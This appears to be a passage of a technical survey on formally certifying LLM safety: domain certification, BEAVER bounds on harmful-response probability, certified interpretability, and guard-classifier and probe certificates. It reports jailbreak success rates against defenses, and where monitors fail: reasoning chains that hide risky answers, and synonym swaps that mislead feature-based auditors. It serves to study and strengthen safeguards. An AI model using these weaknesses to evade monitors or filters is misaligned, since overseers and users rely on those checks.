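Cheng and colleagues later reported that GCG attacks succeeded against erase-and-check 12.4% of the time, and TAP attacks, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, 14.1% of the time. They don't report the filter or the erase limit. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the successful prompts could have exceeded the limit or contained a request that the filter would have missed anyway. But it suggests that the guarantee leaves out a good part of what real attackers do.

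### Domain certification

*Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that checks the model's answer, so it doesn't have to anticipate what an attacker might write, as a prompt filter does. Its guarantee holds for every possible prompt. The method is meant for products with a narrow purpose, such as a medical chatbot that should not help with tax fraud.

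Their method, VALID, uses two models. A large general model $L$ writes the answers. A much smaller guide model $G$, trained from scratch only on text from the intended domain, computes how likely each answer is as a piece of such text. The guide never receives the prompt, so an attacker can't manipulate it directly. For an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the wrapper accepts if

$$L(y \mid x) \;\le\; 2^{kN}\, G(y)$$

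where $k$ sets how strict the test is. If the answer fails, the wrapper draws another one, and after $T$ failures it abstains.

The bound follows almost immediately. If $y$ fails the test for this prompt, the wrapper never returns it. If $y$ passes, the chance of drawing it in any one round is $L(y \mid x)$, which is at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. Adding up the rounds gives, for the wrapped system $M$ and every prompt $x$,

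$$M(y \mid x) \;\le\; T \cdot 2^{kN}\, G(y)$$

For a ten-token answer with $k = 3$ and $T = 1$, $2^{kN}$ is about $10^9$. If the guide gives an off-topic answer a probability of $10^{-25}$, no prompt can make the system return it with a probability above about $10^{-16}$. If the guide gives an on-topic answer a probability of $10^{-8}$, the bound is above one and doesn't restrict the answer.

A prompt such as "repeat after me", followed by the forbidden text, makes that text very likely under $L$, so the wrapper rejects it. To get the text accepted, an attacker has to find a prompt that makes it less likely, but then $L$ will hardly ever produce it.

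Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical system, $L$ was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. When $k$ was set so that the wrapper rejected 10% of genuine in-domain answers, at least 95% of the off-topic test answers had a bound below $10^{-10}$ in all three domains.

Bounding every off-topic answer in the test set is harder than bounding most of them. In the medical domain, a bound of $10^{-5}$ on every off-topic test answer meant rejecting 15% of genuine medical answers. The system's score on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering test, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, counting a question only if the model answered correctly and the wrapper accepted the answer. At a bound of $10^{-10}$, the score was 47.7%.

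The wrapper adds little computation, since the guide is small and most prompts need few rounds. If it rejects 15% of the answers to some prompt, allowing three rounds takes 1.17 draws on average and leaves the prompt unanswered 0.3% of the time. Allowing three rounds instead of one also makes the bound three times as loose.

The biggest weakness is that each bound covers only one exact wording of an answer. Advice on tax fraud can be phrased in many ways, and if $10^{10}$ of them each have a bound of $10^{-10}$, the total bound is one. Emde and colleagues call the sum over all forbidden answers intractable and use the worst answer in a test set instead. They suggest that a deployer who receives ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year should aim for a bound of about $10^{-9}$. That bound is enough for one particular response, but for a list of a thousand responses,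 each would need a bound a thousand times smaller.

One could try to bound the sum through the guide. The bound for all forbidden answers of length $N$ is $T \cdot 2^{kN}$ times the probability that the guide produces any of them. With $k = 3$ and 100 tokens, $2^{kN}$ is about $10^{90}$, so the guide's chance of going off topic would have to be below $10^{-90}$, which no amount of testing could establish.

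The guide also scores answers without their context. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns and a bad one to a question about how often to shower, but a guide trained on tax advice gives it the same probability either way. Emde and colleagues add that the guide may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can keep a medical chatbot on the subject of medicine but can't ensure that its advice is safe.

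That limits its use for frontier models, which people use for almost everything. The guide would need to be trained on text that covers every permitted subject and still assign a very low probability to every dangerous answer. A guide that has learned enough chemistry to accept a student's homework answers would probably also assign a fairly high probability to some answers about toxic chemicals, and the bound would be weakest for those answers.

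## Bounding the probability of a harmful response

VALID bounds the probability of one exact answer, and Emde and colleagues called the sum over all forbidden answers intractable. For a single prompt, though, a program with full access to the model can bound that sum. It can calculate the probability of any response, so it adds up the probabilities of the responses it has checked and treats the rest as unknown. This requires only the model's next-token probabilities, so the program doesn't have to bound attention, layer normalisation or the choice of experts.

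Write $\mu(s)$ for the probability that the model gives response $s$ to the prompt. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. An oracle, which is a fixed program or classifier, decides whether a response violates some property. The quantity to bound is the total probability of the responses that the oracle rejects:

$$V = \sum_{s\,:\,\text{oracle rejects } s} \mu(s)$$

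No program can check every possible response, but a small number of them often carry much of the probability.

### Searching the tree of responses

BEAVER, the verifier that Wadhwa and colleagues built, arranges partial responses in a tree and works through it as follows:

1. Start with the empty text, which has probability 1 and counts as unresolved.
2. Pick the unresolved text with the highest probability.
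3. If the text is a complete response, ask the oracle for a verdict. If it is incomplete, run the model once and replace the text with all its one-token continuations.
4. Repeat until no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, or until the computing budget runs out.

Whenever the search stops, $V$ is at least the total probability of the violations found so far, and at most that total plus the probability of everything unresolved.

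Suppose a user asks an office assistant for a colleague's door code, which is 4711. The reply can start with "No", "4711" or "Sorry", and the tolerance is 0.08.

| Step | Text picked | Result | Bounds on $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty (1.00) | "No" (0.60), "4711" (0.30), "Sorry" (0.10) | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "No" (0.60) | ends here (0.54) or continues (0.06) | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | complete reply "No" (0.54) | accepted | 0 to 0.46 |
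| 4 | "4711" (0.30) | ends here (0.24) or continues (0.06) | 0 to 0.46 |
| 5 | complete reply "4711" (0.24) | rejected | 0.24 to 0.46 |
| 6 | "Sorry" (0.10) | ends here (0.09) or continues (0.01) | 0.24 to 0.46 |
| 7 | complete reply "Sorry" (0.09) | accepted | 0.24 to 0.37 |

The search stops after four runs of the model because the remaining texts have probabilities of 0.06, 0.06 and 0.01. Their sum, 0.13, is the gap between the lower and upper bounds. If the oracle rejects every reply that contains the code, the verifier can reject the whole "4711" branch as soon as it appears, which narrows the bounds to 0.30 and 0.37.

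BEAVER's search order reaches a given tolerance in as few runs of the model as any other order could. A text never becomes more probable as it grows, so every verifier of this kind has to extend all the partial responses with a probability above $\epsilon$, and BEAVER extends no others.

### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts per task. Every prompt combined a request with a system prompt designed to get past the model's safety training. In the privacy task, the oracle looked for 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. In the code task, the model continued a C or C++ file, and the oracle applied fixed rules for detecting insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model finished a sentence, and a classifier scored the result.

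Responses had at most 16 tokens in the privacy task and 32 in the others. The verifier treats a response that reaches the limit as complete, so text that would turn harmful at the 33rd token can count as harmless.

BEAVER certifies a prompt as risky if it proves that $V$ is above 10%, and as safe if it proves that $V$ is at most 10%. Otherwise it leaves the prompt undecided.

| Model | Code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
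|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes in the code and toxicity tasks and 3.5 seconds in the privacy task. Neither model size nor the mixture-of-experts design of Qwen3-30B-A3B was an obstacle.

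The word "safe" is used very loosely here. If a prompt has a 10% probability of producing a violation, someone who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one. A safety case could not rely on such a verdict for any serious harm.

Wadhwa and colleagues also compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples whole responses and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky on toxicity, 1.2 times as many on code and about the same number on privacy. The sampling verifier does badly on toxicity because a 32-token response usually has a tiny probability, so each sample barely moves the bounds. BEAVER can reject all responses that start with the same words once the classifier flags those words.

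But that comparison is between two ways of getting a bound with no sampling error. Sampling does much better for someone who accepts a 5% chance of error, because they can use the binomial bound. On the toxicity prompts, Gemma-3-12B's average violation probability was at least 68%. Seven violations in ten samples would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that $V$ is above 39%, and ten samples take at most 320 runs of the model. BEAVER used 595 runs on average, although it kept searching after the verdict was clear.

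Even the bounds without sampling error depend on computer arithmetic, because the proof treats the probabilities that the model server returns as exact. Those probabilities varied slightly when Wadhwa and colleagues repeated identical runs on Qwen3-4B, which changed between 3 and 6 of the 300 verdicts.

The results also depend on how the deployed system picks tokens. The main experiments used temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens and concentrate the probability on fewer responses. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, a typical deployment setting (temperature 0.7, with unlikely tokens removed) raised the number of prompts certified safe from 53 to 189 and left 9 unresolved. A developer who controls the setting can use these stronger results, but they don't apply to published weights, because anyone who downloads the model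 can raise the temperature.

### Proving danger but not safety

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) also search the tree of responses, but they add up only the violations. Their search uses the model's internal activations to favour partial responses that seem likely to become harmful. Poor guidance weakens the bound but does not invalidate it, because every violation counted is real and has a known probability.

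This works for probabilities far too small to find by ordinary sampling. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, the method generated 1,000 tokens and proved that $V$ was at least $4 \times 10^{-7}$. Sampling the same number of tokens produced no violation, so the binomial interval ran from 0 to 5.2%. Taken together, the results mean that the true value could lie anywhere between $4 \times 10^{-7}$ and about 5%.

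A lower bound can therefore refute a safety claim but can't support one. If a developer claims that the model violates the property at most once in a billion responses to that prompt, the bound proves the claim false. If the search finds nothing, the lower bound is zero, and that bound holds for every model.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of this method and ran it on 50 prompts per task with the same computing budget as BEAVER. On the toxicity task, it certified 20 prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER certified 47, and it could not certify any prompt as safe. The 10% threshold suits BEAVER better, though, because Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for much rarer events.

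Another way to analyse responses is model checking, which proves properties of systems that move between states. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats each partial response as a state and each next token as a transition with a known probability. A user can then ask for the probability that a condition eventually holds, or that it holds at every step.

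The tool LLMCHECKER follows only the most likely tokens to keep the number of states manageable. In one experiment, it kept tokens until they covered 80% of the probability at each step, up to a limit of 15 tokens. After five steps, the retained text may cover only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the probability, and less if the 15-token limit is reached first. The tool puts everything else into a single "rest" state. A probability of zero for a harmful phrase therefore means only that the phrase doesn't occur in the text the tool explored, and it may still occur in the rest.

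The computation is also slow. The tool built 255,085 states and took about 13 hours for five tokens of output from Mistral-7B. BEAVER includes the missing probability in the upper bound on $V$, which is more useful for a safety case.

### Certificates over distributions of prompts

Each of these bounds applies to a single prompt, but a deployed model receives many different ones. One approach is to define a probability distribution over prompts, draw independent samples from it and apply the binomial bound to the results. The certificate then covers the whole distribution, including untested prompts.

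*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability of socially biased responses. Each sample is a set of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, with a random prefix in front. The prefixes come from one of three distributions: random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks, or small embedding-space perturbations of a jailbreak. A bias detector compares the responses within each set, and the certificate is a confidence interval for the probability that a random set gets unbiased responses. Prefixes from the first two distributions can be used on any model that accepts prompts, including closed ones. Chaudhary and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and its bias.

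The same approach can certify how often a model answers questions correctly. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, by Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, does this for precision medicine and general knowledge. *Lumos* (2025) provides a programming language for writing prompt distributions as graphs and drawing the independent samples that the statistics require.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, extended the approach to conversations. They linked related questions about chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime and other illegal activity in a graph, and sampled sequences from it. In one of their distributions, the next question depends on whether the model refused the last one. For the worst model, the certified probability of a catastrophic response in a random conversation was at least 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier did best,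 and Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 did worst.

These certificates are much weaker against attackers than those from randomized smoothing, which hold for whichever input the attacker chooses. Here the random draws are the inputs themselves, so the guarantee covers only the average failure rate over the input distribution. If one prompt in a thousand always defeats the safeguards, the true failure rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds such a prompt succeeds every time.

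BEAVER's extension combines the two kinds of bound. It gives a verdict on each of the 300 prompts with no sampling error, then uses the binomial bound to estimate the risky share of the distribution. A privacy prompt is risky if the model would output a listed address more than 10% of the time. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of privacy prompts and 27% of code prompts were risky for each model.

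Wadhwa and colleagues count open prompts as not risky, so the upper ends of the published intervals aren't upper bounds on the true share of risky prompts. A valid upper bound requires counting open prompts as risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, which had the most prompts certified safe in the table above, this puts the true share between 14% and about 58%.

The distributions are also narrower than their size suggests. The toxicity distribution contains 5,000 prompts, but they come from 50 requests, ten persona templates and 20 extra instructions. The privacy distribution uses a single persona. The certificate does not cover an attacker who invents another persona, and the data give no bound on how much worse the model might do in that case.

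Long conversations weaken guarantees further. If a certificate shows only that each turn is safe with probability at least 99%, given a safe conversation so far, the lower bound on the probability that all 100 turns are safe is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups conversations into types and bounds the transitions between them, which roughly doubles this bound. That helps with moderate failure rates but makes little difference when a safety case needs a very small failure rate.

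### Answers that depart from the reasoning

People often judge whether a reasoning model is behaving safely by reading the chain of reasoning it writes before it answers. Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to test how well the chain predicts the answer. They sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task from two reasoning models, then bounded the violation probability of the answer that followed each chain.

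| Model | Task | Chains that looked safe | Followed by a risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | code | 164 | 80 (49%) |

For toxicity, a chain looked safe if it ended in a decision to refuse. For code, it looked safe if the oracle accepted the code drafted in it. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped before the line where the vulnerability would appear, and the answer then supplied the insecure line. The 49% figure therefore doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to secure code and then wrote something else, although a reader of the chain would still have missed the danger.

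The toxicity results also show that good behaviour is hard to certify. BEAVER could certify the answer as safe after only one of the 301 Qwen chains in which the model decided to refuse. A model can phrase a refusal in very many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance, so most of the probability stays unresolved even if every phrasing is harmless.

### Estimates without a guarantee

Researchers who need numbers for very rare events can give up the proof and estimate them. Importance sampling draws responses from a different model that misbehaves more often, then corrects for the difference. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes this approach, using deliberately unsafe versions of the model under test. Each harmful response $s$ counts with weight

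$$\frac{\mu(s)}{q(s)}$$

where $q(s)$ is its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose the original model gives a single harmful response with probability one in a million and the unsafe version gives it half the time. About half the samples are then harmful, each with weight $2 \times 10^{-6}$, and the average is one in a million. A few dozen samples are enough, whereas ordinary sampling would need millions.

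The original model may produce some harmful responses that the unsafe version rarely produces. The estimate is then likely to be too low, and the samples may not show this. A safety case that relies on the estimate needs a separate argument that the unsafe version covers the ways the original can fail.

Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025) and Jones and colleagues' *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) address rare failures across many prompts. Nazeri and colleagues object that neither guarantees the accuracy of its estimates. This is a real limitation, but both methods are meant to estimate probabilities in the range that matters for severe harms, and BEAVER's upper bounds are not close to that range.

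### The tolerance a catastrophic-risk claim would need

A model that answers a billion requests a year needs a failure probability of about $10^{-16}$ per request to meet Buhl and colleagues' example objective. If other parts of the safety case showed that only one violation in a million could lead to a catastrophe, the limit would rise to $10^{-10}$. To certify a prompt at that level, BEAVER would have to find acceptable responses with a total probability of at least $1 - 10^{-10}$.

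The table shows how the average gap between the bounds shrinks for Qwen3-4B as the tolerance becomes stricter.

| Tolerance | Code: runs of the model | Code: gap | Toxicity: runs of the model | Toxicity: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 39.3% | 82 | 26.8% |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 24.7% | 561 | 22.4% |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 15.3% | 4,068 | 17.8% |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance takes five to seven times as many runs and still leaves most of the gap. If the trend for code continued, reducing the average gap to 1% would take roughly 100 million runs per prompt. Three points are a weak basis for extrapolation, but $10^{-10}$ is clearly out of reach for this method.

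The binomial bound is tighter here too. The 6,126 runs that left a gap of 15.3% would be enough to sample about 190 responses of 32 tokens each. If none of these responses violated the property, $V$ would be below 1.6% with 95% confidence.

Longer responses make the problem much worse. Suppose a model always has two equally likely next tokens, the tolerance is 0.001 and the oracle judges only complete responses. If responses have nine tokens, each has a probability of 1/512, and BEAVER resolves all of them after 511 runs. If they have ten tokens, each has a probability of 1/1,024, which is below the tolerance, so BEAVER resolves none of them and $V$ could be anything from 0 to 1. Resolving every response takes about four billion runs at 32 tokens and $10^{30}$ at 100 tokens. Real models spread probability less evenly across next tokens, but they also write answers with thousands of tokens.

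Gagandeep Singh, one of BEAVER's developers, argues in the talk *Formal Guarantees for Frontier AI* that people wrongly dismiss formal verification as unscalable for frontier AI. BEAVER supports this claim for parameter count. But a better search order can't remove the computation that long responses require, because BEAVER's order is already optimal for reaching a given tolerance. A verifier would need to prove that a whole branch is harmless without exploring it. It can often classify a response as harmful before the response ends, since later words don't undo a leaked password, but a harmless opening can still lead to a harmful ending.

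A developer can avoid the problem by always choosing the most likely token. Each prompt then has only one response, apart from differences caused by rounding, so generating it once shows whether the oracle accepts it. In the code task, this left no prompts undecided and took 27 runs of the model on average. The only remaining uncertainty is which prompts people will send, and an attacker can search for one that produces a harmful response.

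## Certifying internal mechanisms and monitoring components

A developer who can't prove much about a whole language model can try to prove something about one part of it, or about a small network that monitors it. Work on parts draws on mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to identify the algorithm a network's weights implement. Knowing the algorithm may let a proof skip many cases.

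### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on a tiny transformer with one layer, one attention head and no feedforward step. The model reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. The 151 copies trained from different random seeds were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

These proofs give a lower bound on accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas a robustness certificate covers only the inputs near a given one. Each proof consists of a computation on the model's weights and a theorem that, for any weights, the result is at most the true accuracy. The length of the proof is essentially the length of the computation.

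The simplest proof runs the model on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) inputs. To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the model operates. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each step up in number multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4.

The first shortcut checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If the model is right on every such sequence built from an input's numbers, it is also right on that input. The second shortcut, which uses the attention pattern, groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst member of the group each time.

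| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Sequences with up to three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Worst case over all small numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ by one trick, which is to move an average from one part of a sum to another before minimising each part separately. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of $y + (z - y)$, where $y$ is 0 or 10 and $z$ is 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0, but minimising the two parts separately gives $0 - 10 = -10$, because each part uses a different $y$. The average of the second part over $z$ is $0.5 - y$. Moving this average into the first part leaves $0.5$ and $z - 0.5$, whose separate minimums add up to 0. The trick works because the second part depends mostly on $y$, and interpretability can supply facts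 of this kind about a network.

Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. At a given length, the bound was tighter for models whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely, so a proof can also measure how good an explanation is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (*Evaluating Explanations*, 2025) consider this a promising way to compare explanations. They mention two research teams that had published incompatible accounts of the same network, which had learned a mathematical group operation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned the earlier accounts and a new one into proofs, and the new account gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs.

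### Why unexplained errors compound

A proof must cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. The attention scores in the four-number model come from a product of several matrices. Approximating the whole product by its main pattern leaves only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

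For example, a sum of 1,000 terms of size 1 with random signs typically has a magnitude of about 32. A proof that doesn't use the signs has to allow for 1,000, which is about 32 times too large. After four such steps in a row, the bound can be about a million times too large.

Gross and colleagues also had to write their proof strategies by hand for this one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the process with a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations at many layers with one shared list of features. If the description is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ before layer $l$, the error after it is at most

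$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l$$

where $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant and $t_l$ is the new error that the description makes at this layer. The constants multiply. For a synthetic four-layer transformer with only eight numbers per token, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* gives bounds of 20.3, 9.4, 11.6 and 25.7 on them. Their product is about 57,000, so a proof would have to allow an initial error of 0.001 to grow to 57.

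On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the crosscoder bounds were informative within a single feedforward layer but not for the whole model. Part of $t_l$ comes from several features acting on the same neuron. A training penalty raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but also increased reconstruction loss by 20%.

### Circuits in small image classifiers

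A circuit is a subset of a network's components that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. Researchers usually test one by fixing all other components at values such as zero and checking on sample inputs that the output barely changes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a proof instead of samples. It combines the full network and the circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input, then uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs over a whole region of inputs. The paper's algorithm removes a component only if this proof still succeeds without it.

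Every circuit found this way therefore matches the network across the region. Circuits of similar size that Hadad and colleagues found by sampling matched it in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The networks were small image classifiers, and finding a provable circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling.

### Attention heads in GPT-2

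*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* applies the idea to pretrained language models. For a given attention head and position, it tries to prove that no small change to the token vectors would change which token the head attends to most. Other versions bound the share of attention on chosen tokens, or how widely the attention spreads.

To prove that the top token stays the same, the verifier can ignore the softmax, because the token with the highest score also gets the highest weight. It only has to show that each rival's score minus the winner's score stays negative. In a first layer without layer normalisation, this difference is a quadratic function of the changes $\alpha_k$, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1:

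$$c + \sum_k a_k\alpha_k + \sum_k H_{kk}\alpha_k^2 + \sum_{k<l} 2H_{kl}\,\alpha_k\alpha_l \;\le\; c + \sum_k |a_k| + \sum_k \max(0, H_{kk}) + \sum_{k<l} 2|H_{kl}|$$

For example, $-3 + \alpha_1 + 0.5\alpha_1^2 + \alpha_1\alpha_2$ is at most $-3 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 = -0.5$, so the rival can't win. GPT-2 normalises its vectors before computing the scores, which adds an error term to the bound.

One test used 60 sentences with a repeated name to examine two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had labelled both "duplicate-token heads", meaning that they attend to the earlier copy of a repeated word.

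| Head | Fits the label on the original sentence | Certified at radius 0.0005 | At 0.001 | At 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

The heads already differ on the original sentences, though much less than under perturbation, so the paper's claim that inspecting single inputs can't reveal this difference is overstated. Some of the uncertified cases could still be robust, but probably not many, because in a broader test of this layer at radius 0.001 the method certified 70.2% of attention patterns, and attacks failed to change 72.7%.

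A stable attention pattern isn't necessarily useful. In a synthetic model with two heads, the more stable head contributed little because the task required attention to follow the input. Using the certificates to choose which head to remove gave an average accuracy under attack of 84.5% over 20 training runs, compared with 78.5% for a common gradient-based rule.

### An error estimate from 30 samples

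To certify a head in a later layer, the verifier needs a set that contains every vector that could reach that head. The method approximates all earlier layers by a linear function at the original input, then adds a margin for how far the real layers depart from that function. The provable margin is very loose, so the researchers estimated one instead. They measured how much the slopes changed at 30 sampled points, took the largest value and multiplied it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. On the four-layer synthetic transformer, the estimated margin was never more than 1.33% of the provable one.

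The largest of 30 samples isn't an upper bound, even with a safety factor, so the results for later layers are estimates rather than proofs, though the paper calls them sound. When the researchers applied a similar estimate to GPT-2 small's next-token predictions with a factor of 1.5, attacks broke two of the certified cases. They raised the factor to 2, which lowered the certified share at radius 0.002 from 54% to 40%. Attacks then broke no certificates in 450 tests on two models, but those tests included the cases that prompted the new factor, so they are weak evidence about new inputs.

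The largest model tested was GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters. The results for its second layer cover 384 attention patterns from three inputs. At radius 0.0005, the method certified 41.1% of these patterns, taking about 2,700 seconds per input, while CROWN certified 0.8%. Attacks failed to change 90.9% of the patterns, so about half were neither certified nor changed by an attack.

Some of the first-layer results are also doubtful. A sound method can't certify more cases than survive attack. The paper reports that 85.4% of cases were certified and 44.8% survived attack for the amount of attention on a chosen token in GPT-2 small at radius 0.005. Either at least 40% of the cases have false certificates, or the two figures don't measure the same thing. The first-layer results for the top token don't have this problem.

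### Networks that stand in for the model

Researchers often interpret a language model through a replacement network, which imitates part of the model using features that people can label. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the vectors at one layer from a few active features, and a transcoder imitates the feedforward step. An auditor then reads the labels of the active features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which a request about growing a pathogen activates features for pathogens. After a synonym swap, the strongest features concern workplace culture, so the auditor would let the request through.

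In the most affected layer of GPT-2, the original sentence and a version with one word replaced by a synonym shared the equivalent of eight or nine of the autoencoder's top 20 features. The original shared about two with a language model's rephrasing.

Ladner and Althoff checked how faithful a replacement network is by running it alongside the part it replaces and using a verifier to bound the largest difference between their outputs. For the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the bound was typically below 1 in every entry, about as much as paraphrasing changes the model's own vectors. The bound grew in later layers. Attacks also produced larger real differences there, so loose verification doesn't explain the growth.

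Training the layer-6 autoencoder on verified sets reduced the bound by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could prove stability under paraphrasing for only two or three of the top 20 features. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym edits. A faithful replacement network should reflect such changes.

The guarantee also covers less than "all paraphrases". Propagating a set of paraphrases through the whole model makes the bounds too loose, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate set for each layer. They ran sample paraphrases through the model and took the convex hull of the resulting vectors, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. The proof covers every point in that region, but an untested paraphrase could fall outside it. To link the layers into one proof, every possible output of one block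 has to fall inside the set certified for the next. At layer 6, the certified set was about five times too small to meet this condition.

### Probes and safety classifiers

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to detect signs of, for example, deception or misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that probes can use less compute than having another language model read the text, because they reuse activations the model has already computed. Probes are also easy to certify. The formula for linear classifiers gives the exact radius for a linear probe. For a deeper probe, a Lipschitz bound gives a guaranteed radius, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews this approach.

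In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) certified the last layer of guard classifiers, which flag harmful prompts. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran 10,000 toxic prompts through each. They drew a box around the resulting activations and checked whether every point in it would be flagged. Because the last layer is linear, the interval bound on its score is exact and takes almost no time to compute, even for an eight-billion-parameter classifier.

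Every box failed, including smaller boxes around clusters of similar prompts. Ordinary testing would have shown that the single boxes fail, because each contains all the prompts used to build it, and the classifiers gave some of those prompts scores as low as 0.002 to 0.070 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama, even a successful proof would have covered little, because a box built from 9,900 toxic prompts contained only 23% of new toxic prompts.

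Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the activations and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold for flagging a prompt.

| Classifier | Toxic test prompts caught | Calculated share, standard threshold | Calculated share, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% |

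These percentages are exact for the fitted distributions, but there is no proof that toxic prompts follow those distributions, and some of the percentages are higher than the test results while others are lower. The cautious threshold also lowers BERT's overall accuracy from 90% to 70.5%.

The main limitation is that the certificate covers a region of activations, while the attacker chooses a text. Better boxes or distributions wouldn't remove it. To connect the two, a verifier would have to bound the activations that every permitted text can produce, by propagating bounds through the underlying transformer. A failed proof is also hard to interpret, because Kezins and colleagues can't turn a missed point in the box back into a prompt, and there may be no text that produces it.

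Randomized smoothing can certify a detector on the text itself. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for 50 harmful prompts by randomly hiding or replacing tokens. The system flags a prompt if the detector fires on a large enough share of the altered copies. When the required share was 50% or 10%, the average certified number of token changes was zero. One configuration in the paper sets the required share at 0.0046%, or about one copy in 22,000. The system would then also flag any harmless prompt on which the detector misfires that often.

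## From small perturbations to the harms that matter

Most certificates concern whether a model's output stays the same when its input changes slightly. A safety case has to account for people who write whatever prompts they like, and for what happens after the model answers. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security risks. How far those expectations exceed what a certificate shows depends on which inputs the perturbation set contains and how closely the output property relates to harm.

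### The inputs an attacker would use

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* mostly uses radii of 0.001 to 0.002 or less for its GPT-2 results. For comparison, the paper measures how far each of the 30,522 token vectors in BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, lies from its nearest neighbour, using the largest difference in any one coordinate as the distance. The closest pair is 0.030 apart and the median distance is 0.106, so radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the distance needed to swap the closest pair of tokens and 1–2% of the median distance. GPT-2's vectors may be spaced differently, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the GPT-2 results.

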